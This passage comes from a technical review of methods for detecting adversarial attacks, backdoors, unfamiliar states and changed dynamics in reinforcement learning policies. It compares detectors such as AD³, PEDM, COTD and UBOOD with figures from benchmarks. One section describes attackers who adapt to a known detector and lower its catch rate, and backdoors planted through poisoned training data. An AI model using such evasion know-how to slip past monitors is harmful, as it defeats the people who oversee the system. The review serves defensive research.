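These are strong results at a strict threshold, though an FPR of 1% still means about five false alarms in a clean run of 500 steps. The local-minimum argument might explain why curvature is informative at all, but it doesn't explain which attacks are easiest to detect. The detector catches nearly all FGSM perturbations, even though FGSM takes a single step and has no particular reason to end at a local minimum. The Carlini–Wagner and elastic net attacks minimise a cost plus a distance, which is almost exactly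 what the argument assumes, but they are the hardest to detect, possibly because their perturbations are smaller.

A simpler version of the detector adds random noise to the observation and measures how much the cost changes, without subtracting the straight-line extrapolation. In Robotank, it detected 41% of FGSM perturbations, compared with 99.9% for the curvature version.

### Watching the order of the actions

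Tekgul and Marchal's detector, AD³, uses only the agent's actions, not its observations, so it would suit an operator who has no access to the policy network. The rate at which a policy follows one action with another tends to be fairly regular, and an attack disturbs that regularity.

AD³ first records 12 clean episodes and estimates, for every pair of actions, how often one follows the other. During operation, it estimates the same frequencies for the current episode and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets. It sets a threshold for the divergence using another 24 clean episodes, and raises an alarm only if the divergence stays high over a window of recent steps (200 for Pong).

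Suppose that in clean play "up" follows "up" 90% of the time and "down" follows it 10% of the time. If an attack makes both equally likely, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Early in an episode, chance alone can produce a noticeable divergence. After ten such transitions, a clean run has about a 7% chance of containing seven or fewer repeats of "up", and seven repeats give a divergence of 0.15 nats. AD³ therefore ignores the start of each episode, which in Pong is the first 400 steps, or about 27 seconds of play.

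Tekgul and Marchal tested the detector on three games with three training algorithms and five attacks, using a perturbation size of 0.01 per pixel. They scored whole episodes, so recall is the share of attacked episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. In Pong, precision and recall were perfect for all 15 combinations of algorithm and attack. In Freeway, they were perfect for 12. The other three had no false alarms, but recall fell to between 0.5 and 0.8 because the attacks changed few of the agent's actions, only 20% to 30% in some episodes.

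Detection was harder in Breakout because an attacked episode can end after 112 steps, before the estimate has settled. For the policy trained with deep Q-learning, precision was 0.7 and recall was 1 under four of the attacks. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, about 43% of the clean ones raised a false alarm. Under the fifth attack, precision and recall were both only 0.2.

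Even the good results are somewhat optimistic, because Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings for each game and policy by searching for the best combination of precision and recall. That search requires examples of attacks, which an operator with only clean runs would not have. They designed AD³ for attacks that continue throughout an episode and left brief or targeted attacks to future work.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot policies that plan several actions ahead. Its monitor, STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap and adds up the differences. A robot may pass an obstacle on either side, for example, but it should not keep switching between them. STAC is meant to detect policy failures whatever their cause, not attacks specifically.

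### When the attacker knows about the detector

Unlike a sensor fault, an attack may change in response to a detector. An unaware attacker computes a perturbation only to mislead the policy, while an aware attacker knows which detector is in use and accounts for it. A high true positive rate (TPR) against unaware attackers is therefore little evidence of a high TPR against aware ones. The operator sets the threshold from clean runs, which cannot be used to estimate the TPR against either kind of attacker.

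Lin and colleagues tested only attackers unaware of the detector and called defence against aware ones an open problem. They suggested that past frames might help, because an attacker cannot change frames the agent has already stored. Tekgul and Marchal also tested AD³ against attacks that did not take the detector into account.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested both kinds. At an FPR of 1%, the curvature detector's average TPR fell from 85.5% to 63% against a detector-aware version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The lowest TPR was 38%, in Seaquest. They considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect on the policy, since perturbations that were harder to detect also tended to do less harm. The 2019 detector did much worse in another test with a detector-aware attacker, where its TPR fell to about 1%, no better than raising alarms at random.

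Xiong and colleagues also tested both, but measured the policy's reward rather than the detection rate. In the worst of 40 combinations of task, policy and attack, an aware attacker reduced the reward by a further 28%. But in more than half of the combinations, the reward rose. An attacker who learns more about the target should not do worse, because they can always reuse the earlier attack. The aware attacks were therefore probably weaker than they could have been, and a better one might have reduced the reward by more than 28%.

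This is a general weakness of such tests. They show that a particular attack failed, not that every attack would fail.

Two papers from 2026 test or train their detectors against attackers who adapt to them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that a certain trigger later causes bad behaviour. It scores each step by a measure of uncertainty. Backdoors designed with this detector in mind took hold only when the attacker had tampered with more than 40% of the data. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) trains the detector in a two-player game against an attacker that learns to respond to it, and penalises the detector for each false alarm. The attacks target vehicles that choose routes from reported travel times, not a reinforcement learning policy, but the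 same kind of training could be used to protect a policy.

### A limit on every detector

However good a detector is, it cannot separate attacked runs from clean ones if both have the same distribution. Let P be the distribution of everything the detector records in a clean run, and Q the distribution in an attacked run. Any detector amounts to a set A of recordings that raise an alarm. If we count whole runs instead of steps, its TPR is Q(A) and its FPR is P(A), so

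$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; \max_A \left| Q(A) - P(A) \right|.$$

The right-hand side is called the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Pinsker's inequality bounds it above by $\sqrt{D/2}$, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the whole run.

Suppose an attack produces an average of 0.0001 nats of evidence per step. Over 500 steps this adds up to 0.05 nats, so the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 16 percentage points. A detector that raises a false alarm in 5% of clean runs can catch at most 21% of attacked runs. The weakest sensor noise in the earlier example produced 0.0134 nats per step, more than 100 times as much.

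Feature vectors, curvature and action probabilities make the evidence already in the observations easier to find, but they do not raise this limit, because the policy network computes them from those same observations. An independent source of information, such as a second sensor that the attacker does not control, can raise the limit.

How much harm an attacker can do within this limit depends on how far they can change the observations. If every false observation must stay close to the true state, the recordings of a lander that is about to crash will eventually show the danger. An attacker who can replace the observations completely could make the recordings show a perfect landing while the craft crashes.

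### The man-in-the-middle bound

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses an attacker with this kind of access. The attacker first watches the system for $t_b$ steps to learn how it responds to actions. He then takes control of the system and sends the agent states simulated from what he has learned. The agent has no model of the system, only the Q-values it learned over $t_a$ steps of its own.

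The agent can still check whether the simulated world is worth as much as the real one. For each action u in state x, their detector averages the Bellman deviation

$$d = \hat{Q}(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat{V}(x'),$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the learned Q-value, r the reward, x′ the next state and $\hat{V}(x')$ the highest Q-value there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the Q-values are accurate and the system is real, the average is close to zero.

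Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10 with a probability of 80%, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.4, its Q-value is 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2. If the attacker has estimated the probability as 70%, his simulation is worth 1 + 0.4 × 7 = 3.8 on average, so the deviation settles at 0.4.

The agent's Q-values contain errors too. If none is off by more than $\bar{\epsilon}$, the average deviation in the real system stays below $(1+\gamma)\bar{\epsilon}$, which serves as the threshold. Under attack, the same errors can hide part of the deviation, so guaranteed detection without false alarms requires

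$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar{\epsilon},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest deviation that the attacker's mistakes cause for any state and action. Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. If the example's 0.4 is the smallest deviation, every Q-value must be accurate to within about 0.14. If the attacker is active only half of the time, the average deviation halves, and the Q-values must be twice as accurate.

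The condition is strict because a single action can make $\Phi_{\min}$ zero. This happens when all the action's possible next states have the same value, since the attacker's mistakes about their probabilities then cause no deviation. The guarantee no longer holds in this case, but the detector may still succeed because it uses the largest deviation it finds.

Their lower bound shows that no detector can be sure of detecting the attack unless the agent's learning time $t_a$ grows at least in proportion to the attacker's learning time $t_b$. Their detector achieves this rate. Each side's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of its learning time, so if the attacker's learning time doubles, the agent's must roughly double too.

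The constant of proportionality can be very large, however. For their detector, the required time grows as

$$t_a \propto t_b \, \frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The fraction is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value used in the paper's experiment, and about 4 million for γ = 0.99, a common choice for Atari games. The guarantee also holds only as the attacked run becomes very long, and it does not bound the detection delay.

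Their experiment used a random walk with 11 states and three actions. In one test, the agent learned from 5,000 steps and the attacker from 1,000, and the detector distinguished the attacked run from the clean one. They then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A nearly straight line separated the combinations with a high detection rate from those with a low rate, as the theory predicts.

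The detector needs a reward at every step, which many operators will not have after training. Each combination of state and action must also occur often enough for the detector to compute an average. Atari frames hardly ever repeat exactly, so this is impossible for them, though it is easy with 33 combinations. Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks and continuous states to future work.

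## How are unfamiliar states and changed dynamics detected?

A policy can fail even when its sensors are accurate and nobody is attacking it. The lander may tumble to an angle that rarely occurred in training, which is an unfamiliar state, or its main engine may lose power, which changes the dynamics because the usual actions no longer have their usual effect. Researchers disagree about which of these to call OOD. An unfamiliar state is visible in a single observation, but changed dynamics may be visible only in how one observation follows another.

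### Disagreement among value networks

A network that estimates Q-values outputs one number per action, and that number doesn't indicate how much training data supports it. Comparing the estimates of several networks trained on the same task can provide this information. The networks start from different random weights, and their estimates converge in states with plenty of training data but still differ in states that training hardly reached.

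Suppose four networks estimate the value of firing the lander's main engine. In a familiar state they return 118, 121, 120 and 121, which have a variance of 1.5. In an unfamiliar state they return 60, 140, 95 and 185, which have a variance of about 2,200. The mean is 120 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two states apart.

The variance is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, and more data doesn't remove it. The networks should still agree on the average outcome of a gusty but familiar landing.

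*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in a grid world of 12 by 4 squares. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. In the test world, the start and goal switched sides. A single network had ten output heads, and each data point had a 20% chance of being used to train each head. Throughout 10,000 training episodes, the average variance across the heads' outputs was higher in the mirrored world than in the original.

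Another method tested was dropout, which runs a single network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and takes the variance of the results. It was unreliable because, at some stages of training, the variance was higher in the familiar world than in the mirrored one.

A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), added a threshold and named the detector UBOOD. The threshold is the mean variance on training data plus one standard deviation. If the variances were normally distributed, about 16% of familiar steps would exceed it, which is a high false-alarm rate.

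The measure of success was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the grid world, the versions with several heads scored from 0.674, when the start and goal had moved by one square, to 0.958 for a much larger shift. The lowest score is barely above the 0.667 that a detector would get by always raising an alarm if half of the samples were out-of-distribution. In a version of LunarLander, the policy trained with the landing pad at the upper left and was tested with the pad moved towards the lower right. The best score there was 0.903, while dropout never scored above 0.484.

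The ten heads share their hidden layers, which saves computation. But if those layers map an unfamiliar state to the same features as a familiar one, the heads' outputs will differ no more than they do for the familiar one.

Later results with value ensembles are mixed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a robot planner in which a language model sometimes proposed impossible skills, such as picking up a table. The Q-functions gave some of these proposals wrongly high values, so the planner selected them. An ensemble's variance was about ten times as large on such inputs as on familiar ones. A threshold could therefore separate the two groups, but setting it required examples of both.

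In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) changed the mass of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and found that several existing ensembles didn't detect the change reliably. Two methods failed to separate familiar masses from unfamiliar ones, and two others succeeded only at some stages of training. Their own method, UARL, adds runs from a modified simulator to the training data. On these runs, it penalises each value network for matching its usual training target, which makes the networks disagree. UARL separated the masses consistently. However, the modified runs also varied the mass, so this result doesn't show that the networks would disagree after a change absent from the training data.

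### Entropy of the policy

Many policies are trained without Q-values and output action probabilities directly. For these, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed PEOC, which uses the entropy of the probabilities as its anomaly score:

$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

High entropy in a policy's action probabilities may be a sign of an unfamiliar state, because training usually makes the policy more decisive in the states it meets. With four actions, the entropy is 0.17 nats if the policy gives one action 97% and the others 1% each, and it reaches its maximum of 1.39 nats if each action gets 25%. Calculating the entropy takes almost no extra computation, and only the threshold needs fitting.

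The researchers tested PEOC on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. They trained 40 policies on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. Observations from new levels served as the OOD data. The fully trained policies had a median AUROC of only 0.63, with individual policies ranging from 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors that used only the images, not the policy, had medians of 0.65 to 0.69.

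The same policies were better detectors after only the first of their 150 training updates, with a median AUROC of 0.74. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the game and later keeps only those that matter for its score. The result undermines the case for entropy, because one update can hardly have made the policy decisive in familiar states.

Some of the misses may not be real failures, because a policy that has learned to jump over obstacles may be right to jump with 99% probability on a level it has never played. Entropy can also be high in a familiar state where two actions are equally good, as with the Pong actions that move the paddle the same way.

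### Why a network can be confident far from its training data

Low entropy in an unfamiliar state results partly from how common networks work. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies classifiers built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input.

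As an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. Every output then changes linearly with α, and the gap between the largest output and the others keeps growing. Softmax converts the outputs into probabilities that depend on these gaps. With two actions, a gap of 0.5 gives the preferred action a probability of 62%. Scaling the input up tenfold widens the gap to about 5, which raises the probability to 99.3%.

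Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the network's weights, the highest probability approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. The proof also covers a policy that computes its action probabilities in this way. It doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so can't be scaled up without limit. It also doesn't show that confidence is high just outside the training data, where many real faults would put the agent.

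The same geometry helps a value ensemble. Far from the data, each head's output also follows a straight line, but with a different slope. Two heads that disagree by 3 points at one distance would disagree by about 30 at ten times that distance. We therefore have more reason to trust disagreement than entropy in extreme states, at least when the features fed to the heads still change with the input.

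### The smallest error among many predictions

Both scores depend on the current observation and, for Q-values, the action. They don't use the action's outcome, so they cannot directly detect that an engine has lost power. Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM, compares the outcome with a transition model's predictions.

PEDM trains five neural networks on different random resamplings of the same clean transitions. Each network takes an observation and an action and predicts a mean and a variance for every number in the next observation. PEDM draws 200 samples from each network, which gives 1,000 possible next observations. The anomaly score is the smallest mean squared error between any of these samples and the actual next observation.

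In a simplified example of the calculation, two networks each produce two samples of one reading, the lander's vertical velocity. When the main engine fires, the samples are −0.40, −0.43, −0.45 and −0.41.

- If the engine works and the actual velocity is −0.42, the squared errors are 0.0004, 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.0001, so the score is 0.0001.
- If the engine is weak and the velocity is −0.52, the errors are 0.0144, 0.0081, 0.0049 and 0.0121, so the score is 0.0049, or 49 times as high.

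Haider and colleagues found that using the smallest error among the samples worked better than using the mean, median or largest. The smallest error can stay low even when an event is hard to predict. For example, when a leg is about to touch the ground, the samples spread widely, and one of them is probably close to what happens. With enough samples, though, one would be close to almost any outcome, including a faulty one. They did not see this problem with 200 samples per network.

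PEDM was tested on four simulated tasks: Cartpole, Reacher, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Pusher (an arm that pushes an object). The faults scaled the robot's mass, scaled or shifted its actions, added noise to them, or applied a constant outside force. Each fault began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode. The table gives the average AUROC for severe faults.

| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
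|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| PEDM, using only the variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Distance to nearest clean observations | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Distance to nearest clean transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recurrent prediction (Danesh and Fern) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The second row shows why a transition detector needs the prediction error. Haider and colleagues suspect that the five networks often make similar wrong predictions with too little spread. Another, simpler reason is that the samples depend only on the observation and action, so their variance is the same whether or not the engine then works. Mittag and colleagues likewise treat ensemble disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete anomaly score.

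For minor faults, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. Several other detectors did much worse than chance, with values as low as 0.23 in Cartpole. Cartpole and Pusher begin with a short phase in which the robot moves to a stable position. Clean data contain few steps from this phase, so detectors that flag rare observations scored these steps higher than the later, faulty ones.

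Setting the threshold was also difficult. A threshold equal to the highest error on five held-out clean episodes gave an F1 score of 0.92 in Cartpole but only 0.60 in HalfCheetah, where using the average error instead gave 0.83. HalfCheetah's episodes have 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200, so the held-out data contained more extreme peaks.

PEDM can also miss changes that are visible only over several steps. Aljaafari and colleagues retested it with time-correlated noise added to the state itself, which alters the dynamics. In Cartpole and Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.66, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for DEEDEE's two window statistics.

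### Recurrent prediction

Danesh and Fern used a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, to predict each reading from its past values rather than only the latest one. The network predicts quantiles instead of a single value. Given 0.9, for example, it returns the value that the next reading should fall below 90% of the time. Feeding it random numbers between 0 and 1 therefore produces samples of the next reading. Their detector draws eight samples from each of five networks and averages the absolute errors.

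They also built a set of benchmarks from seven simulated tasks, including LunarLander and Ant. Besides the sensor faults, the benchmarks include four changes in dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts such as weaker engines or longer poles. Each task comes with 10,000 clean runs, and each fault with 1,000 runs in which it starts at a random time. In LunarLander, the changes in dynamics lowered the policy's average return more than any sensor fault did, from 214 to about 117 with wind, 101 with altered gravity and 81 with altered engines.

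The changes in dynamics were also harder to detect. Averaged over four kinds of prediction model, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across tasks for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in dynamics. In Acrobot, replacing the recurrent memory with a window of past readings lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78.

The recurrent detector usually raised an alarm within three to seven steps of a change in dynamics. But its false-alarm rate was around 10%, and even random, independent alarms at that rate would start after about nine steps. Danesh and Fern consider the rate far too high for practical use.

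Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, and the recurrent detector did poorly in their tests. One reason may be that it predicts readings without using the agent's action. If the lander falls faster than expected, the cause could be a weak engine or the agent's decision not to fire it, and the detector has to distinguish the two from the readings alone.

### Reconstructing a transition

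Prashant and colleagues designed COTD to detect both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics with a single detector. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A variational one compresses the input into a probability distribution, and a conditional one also uses extra information in both steps. Here the input is the next state $s_2$, and the extra information is the current state $s_1$. The action is not a separate input, because the fixed policy determines it from $s_1$.

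The networks learn from transitions in the training environment, so they should reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly. If the engine weakens, $s_2$ no longer follows $s_1$ as it did in training, and the reconstruction error should rise. The error should also rise if the lander reaches a state it seldom met in training, even with a working engine. COTD trains five networks and raises an alarm only if the errors of all five reach the threshold.

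### What the conformal threshold guarantees

Prashant and colleagues record the reconstruction errors over a clean run and set the threshold so that a chosen fraction δ of the errors, such as 5%, fall below it. They state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ.

With a single network and δ = 0.05, about 95% of normal errors would lie above the threshold. If OOD transitions tend to have errors at least as large as normal ones, at least 95% of OOD errors would lie above it too, which gives the guaranteed TPR. But 95% of normal transitions would also raise an alarm. With δ = 0.95, the FPR falls to 5%, and so does the guaranteed TPR. The FPR and the guaranteed TPR are always equal, so a detector that raised alarms at random could provide the same guarantee.

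Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed TPR brings a high FPR, and they use five networks partly to reduce the FPR. But with δ = 0.05, between 75% and 95% of normal transitions would still raise an alarm. Requiring all five networks to agree also lowers the guaranteed TPR to 75%.

Conformal prediction can guarantee the false-alarm rate, which is more useful. As in the conformal version of MDX, a threshold at the 950th of 999 sorted clean errors gives an FPR of 5%, however poor the autoencoder is. This requires the 999 errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Transitions from a changed environment are not exchangeable with normal ones, so the TPR has no such guarantee.

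The published calibration procedure uses consecutive steps, which can violate the assumption. Suppose one clean landing in ten starts with a strong sideways push, and every error in those landings is larger than every error in calm ones. An operator who calibrates on a single landing will probably get a calm one. The FPR is then 5% in calm landings and 100% in pushed ones, or 14.5% overall if the landings are equally long. The average is still 13.1% after including the one-in-ten chance of calibrating on a pushed landing. Recording more steps of the same landing would not help, because they would all be calm or all be pushed.

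Taking one random transition from each of 999 landings would avoid this problem. Another option is to keep only the largest error from each landing. With 99 clean landings and a threshold at the 95th-smallest of these maxima, at most 5% of new clean landings would contain a false alarm. A limit on false alarms per landing is closer to what an operator needs, but the threshold is higher, so more faults go undetected.

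### What the COTD experiments found

Because the guarantee implies so little about detection, the case for COTD depends on its experiments. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. Half used the original environment, a quarter had random changes to the actions, and a quarter had altered physical parameters such as gravity, wind or mass. To test for unfamiliar states, they compared rarely visited states with highly random transitions to frequently visited, predictable ones. The table gives the AUROC, with a dash where they reported no result because the detector was not designed for that case.

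| Task and test | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER | UBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, unfamiliar states | 0.85 | – | – | 0.85 |
| LunarLander, altered parameters | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| LunarLander, altered actions | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | – |
| Ant, unfamiliar states | 0.94 | – | – | 0.88 |
| Ant, altered parameters | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Ant, altered actions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | – |
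| Pendulum, unfamiliar states | 0.80 | – | – | 0.82 |
| Pendulum, altered parameters | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Pendulum, altered actions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 | – |
| CartPole, unfamiliar states | 0.77 | – | – | 0.76 |
| CartPole, altered parameters | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| CartPole, altered actions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 | – |

COTD's main strength is that it is competitive on all three kinds of test, but DEXTER detected altered actions better in three of the four tasks, and UBOOD did about as well as COTD on unfamiliar states in three. This comparison used the dropout version of UBOOD, which its developers had found unreliable, so an ensemble might have done better. An AUROC of 0.70 to 0.86 for altered parameters also means many missed changes at any tolerable false-alarm rate.

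Prashant and colleagues report that training the networks on states two steps apart made detection more accurate but slower.

### The two blind spots

A detector that checks single observations can miss changed dynamics for as long as the policy copes with them. In Haider and colleagues' Cartpole experiments, the policy corrected even severe disturbances, so the pole stayed upright and the observations looked ordinary. Distance to the nearest clean observations had an AUROC of 0.49, while PEDM had 0.96 because the actions no longer had their usual effect. A single-observation detector would raise an alarm only once the policy had lost control and the pole was at an unusual angle. Value disagreement and policy entropy have the same weakness. In the COTD experiments, UBOOD's AUROC was lower for altered parameters than for unfamiliar states in all four tasks.

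A transition model can miss the opposite case, in which the agent is in an unfamiliar state but the dynamics are unchanged. With its engines off, the lander gains the same downward speed at each step whether it is above the pad or far to one side. A model that has learned this rule predicts the next observation accurately in both places, so its error stays low even where the policy may never have learned to return to the pad. A transition model that generalises better is therefore worse at detecting unfamiliar states. The backward model that Mittag and colleagues add in their transition detector might generalise in the same way.

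COTD is meant to avoid this problem because its networks should reconstruct rare transitions badly. But its encoder receives the next state itself, and a flexible network may learn to copy it. Mittag and colleagues warn that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct OOD inputs with low error. The COTD experiments don't show how serious this problem is for other transition models, since they omit PEDM's results on unfamiliar states.

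An operator who runs a value ensemble alongside a transition model must decide what to do when only one of them raises an alarm. Prashant and colleagues count an improbable transition as OOD even if the value networks agree. If the transition is probable but the value networks disagree, they count it as normal, reasoning that the uncertainty must come from states the agent may reach later. The lander that has drifted far to one side could be counted as normal under this rule if the transition model generalises well. The operator would then miss an early warning while the craft may still be high enough for a safer controller to bring it back.

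## How do detectors compare when they face the same faults?

Most researchers choose the tasks, faults and thresholds for testing their own detector, so comparing an AUROC of 0.85 from one paper with 0.90 from another doesn't show which detector is better. In 2026, Mittag and colleagues published two studies that run many detectors on identical data. OOD-RL-Bench, from July, uses one LunarLander policy, and a follow-up from November uses 60 policies in six tasks.

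For OOD-RL-Bench, they fitted eight detectors on 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps. They then recorded 20 perturbed runs for each of nine faults, which always began at step 166 and lasted until the end. Four of the faults are noise, dropped readings, shuffled channels and delayed observations. The other five work as follows:

- A regime switch moves every reading by up to two standard deviations and widens its spread.
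- A stuck engine keeps repeating one action, whatever the policy commands.
- Scaled dynamics multiply every change in the craft's state by a constant.
- Action-dependent dynamics do the same, but only when the main engine fires.
- Gradual drift builds up the scaling over 200 steps.

### Why late steps look abnormal in clean runs

To compute an AUROC, researchers often label the steps before the fault as normal and the later steps of the same run as perturbed, as Aljaafari and colleagues did. This inflates the AUROC if the detector's score also rises during clean runs. Suppose a detector's scores on a clean run are 1.0, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.3 at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400. If a fault begins at step 166 but doesn't change these scores, the three later scores still exceed the first, and the AUROC is a perfect 1.

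Mittag and colleagues therefore pair each perturbed run with a clean run that uses the same random seed. Their matched-time evaluation compares the perturbed run's scores after the fault begins with the clean run's scores from the same steps. In the example, both sets of scores are 1.4, 1.9 and 2.3, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be for a fault without effect. If the fault added 0.2 to each perturbed score, the perturbed score would be higher in six of the nine possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67.

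The correction greatly lowers some detectors' scores. One of the eight, Lyapunov divergence, finds the stretch of clean data most similar to the current run and measures how fast the two then move apart. Its average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance. The average for PEDM, the transition model that takes the smallest error among many sampled predictions, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

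In one check, clean runs were labelled as if a fault had begun at step 166. A detector whose scores don't drift during a run should get an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. Lyapunov divergence got 0.812 and five other detectors got between 0.64 and 0.68, so drift alone can raise a detector's AUROC. A density detector got 0.376, so drift can also lower the AUROC and hide a real fault.

In the November study, eight of fifteen detectors, including PEDM but not DEXTER, separated early from late steps in clean runs. Drift therefore probably doesn't explain why DEXTER beat PEDM on time-correlated noise in earlier comparisons.

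When the fault acts during the run, the craft and its twin follow different paths, so they are matched only by time. A craft that is still tumbling at step 300 might be compared with one that has already landed. The detector could then score well by recognising that a craft is still flying, even if it doesn't react to the fault.

### Which faults are hard to detect?

The table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault in OOD-RL-Bench. "Window statistics" refers to the rolling-window detector. The density detector estimates how common each observation is in clean data and flags the rare ones. A delay of 334 steps means the detector raised no alarm before the run ended.

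| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Its delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Shuffled channels | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Dropped readings | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Regime switch | Recording | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Scaled dynamics | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
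| Stuck engine | Live run | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradual drift | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The first four faults change the readings so visibly that at least one detector finds them almost at once. The density detector has no information about the engine, so it detects the stuck engine indirectly, because a craft that keeps firing the same engine soon reaches unusual positions and speeds. PEDM can detect this fault only through its prediction error, which can rise because PEDM predicts the next state from the action the policy commanded while the engine carries out a different one.

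These figures also depend on how strong the faults are. The AUROC of 0.927 for scaled dynamics was measured with every change in the craft's state at 2.2 times its normal size. When the changes were only 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608.

The lowest figure, 0.636 for action-dependent dynamics, may partly result from the labels. Mittag and colleagues count every step after the onset as perturbed, although this fault alters only the steps at which the main engine fires. Suppose that is 27% of them. A detector that recognised every altered step perfectly and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of

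$$0.27 \times 1 + 0.73 \times 0.5 = 0.635.$$

The same objection applies to gradual drift, because its first steps are nearly clean, but not to delayed observations, because every step after the onset contains old data.

### A high AUROC can come with a late alarm

Averaged over the nine faults, the detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
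| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranks first by AUROC and last by delay. Its average delay is 272 of the 334 steps that remain after the fault begins. The delay is long because Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest clean score, whereas they used a high percentile for most of the other detectors. The November study used the 95th percentile for PEDM too, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. The tasks and faults in that study were different and generally easier, so the threshold may not account for the entire improvement.

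Comparing detectors only by their delays can also be misleading. For action-dependent dynamics, the cumulative sum raised the earliest alarms, after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so most of those alarms would probably have come without any fault. Window statistics seem the better compromise between AUROC and delay in this benchmark. For scaled dynamics, their AUROC was 0.899, not far below PEDM's 0.927, and they raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

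### ACTI: comparing a forward and a backward model

This ranking comes from one policy in one task, so it may not hold elsewhere. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each of six simulated tasks: LunarLander, Acrobot, the walking robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a miniature version of Breakout. They fitted and calibrated all fifteen detectors separately for each policy.

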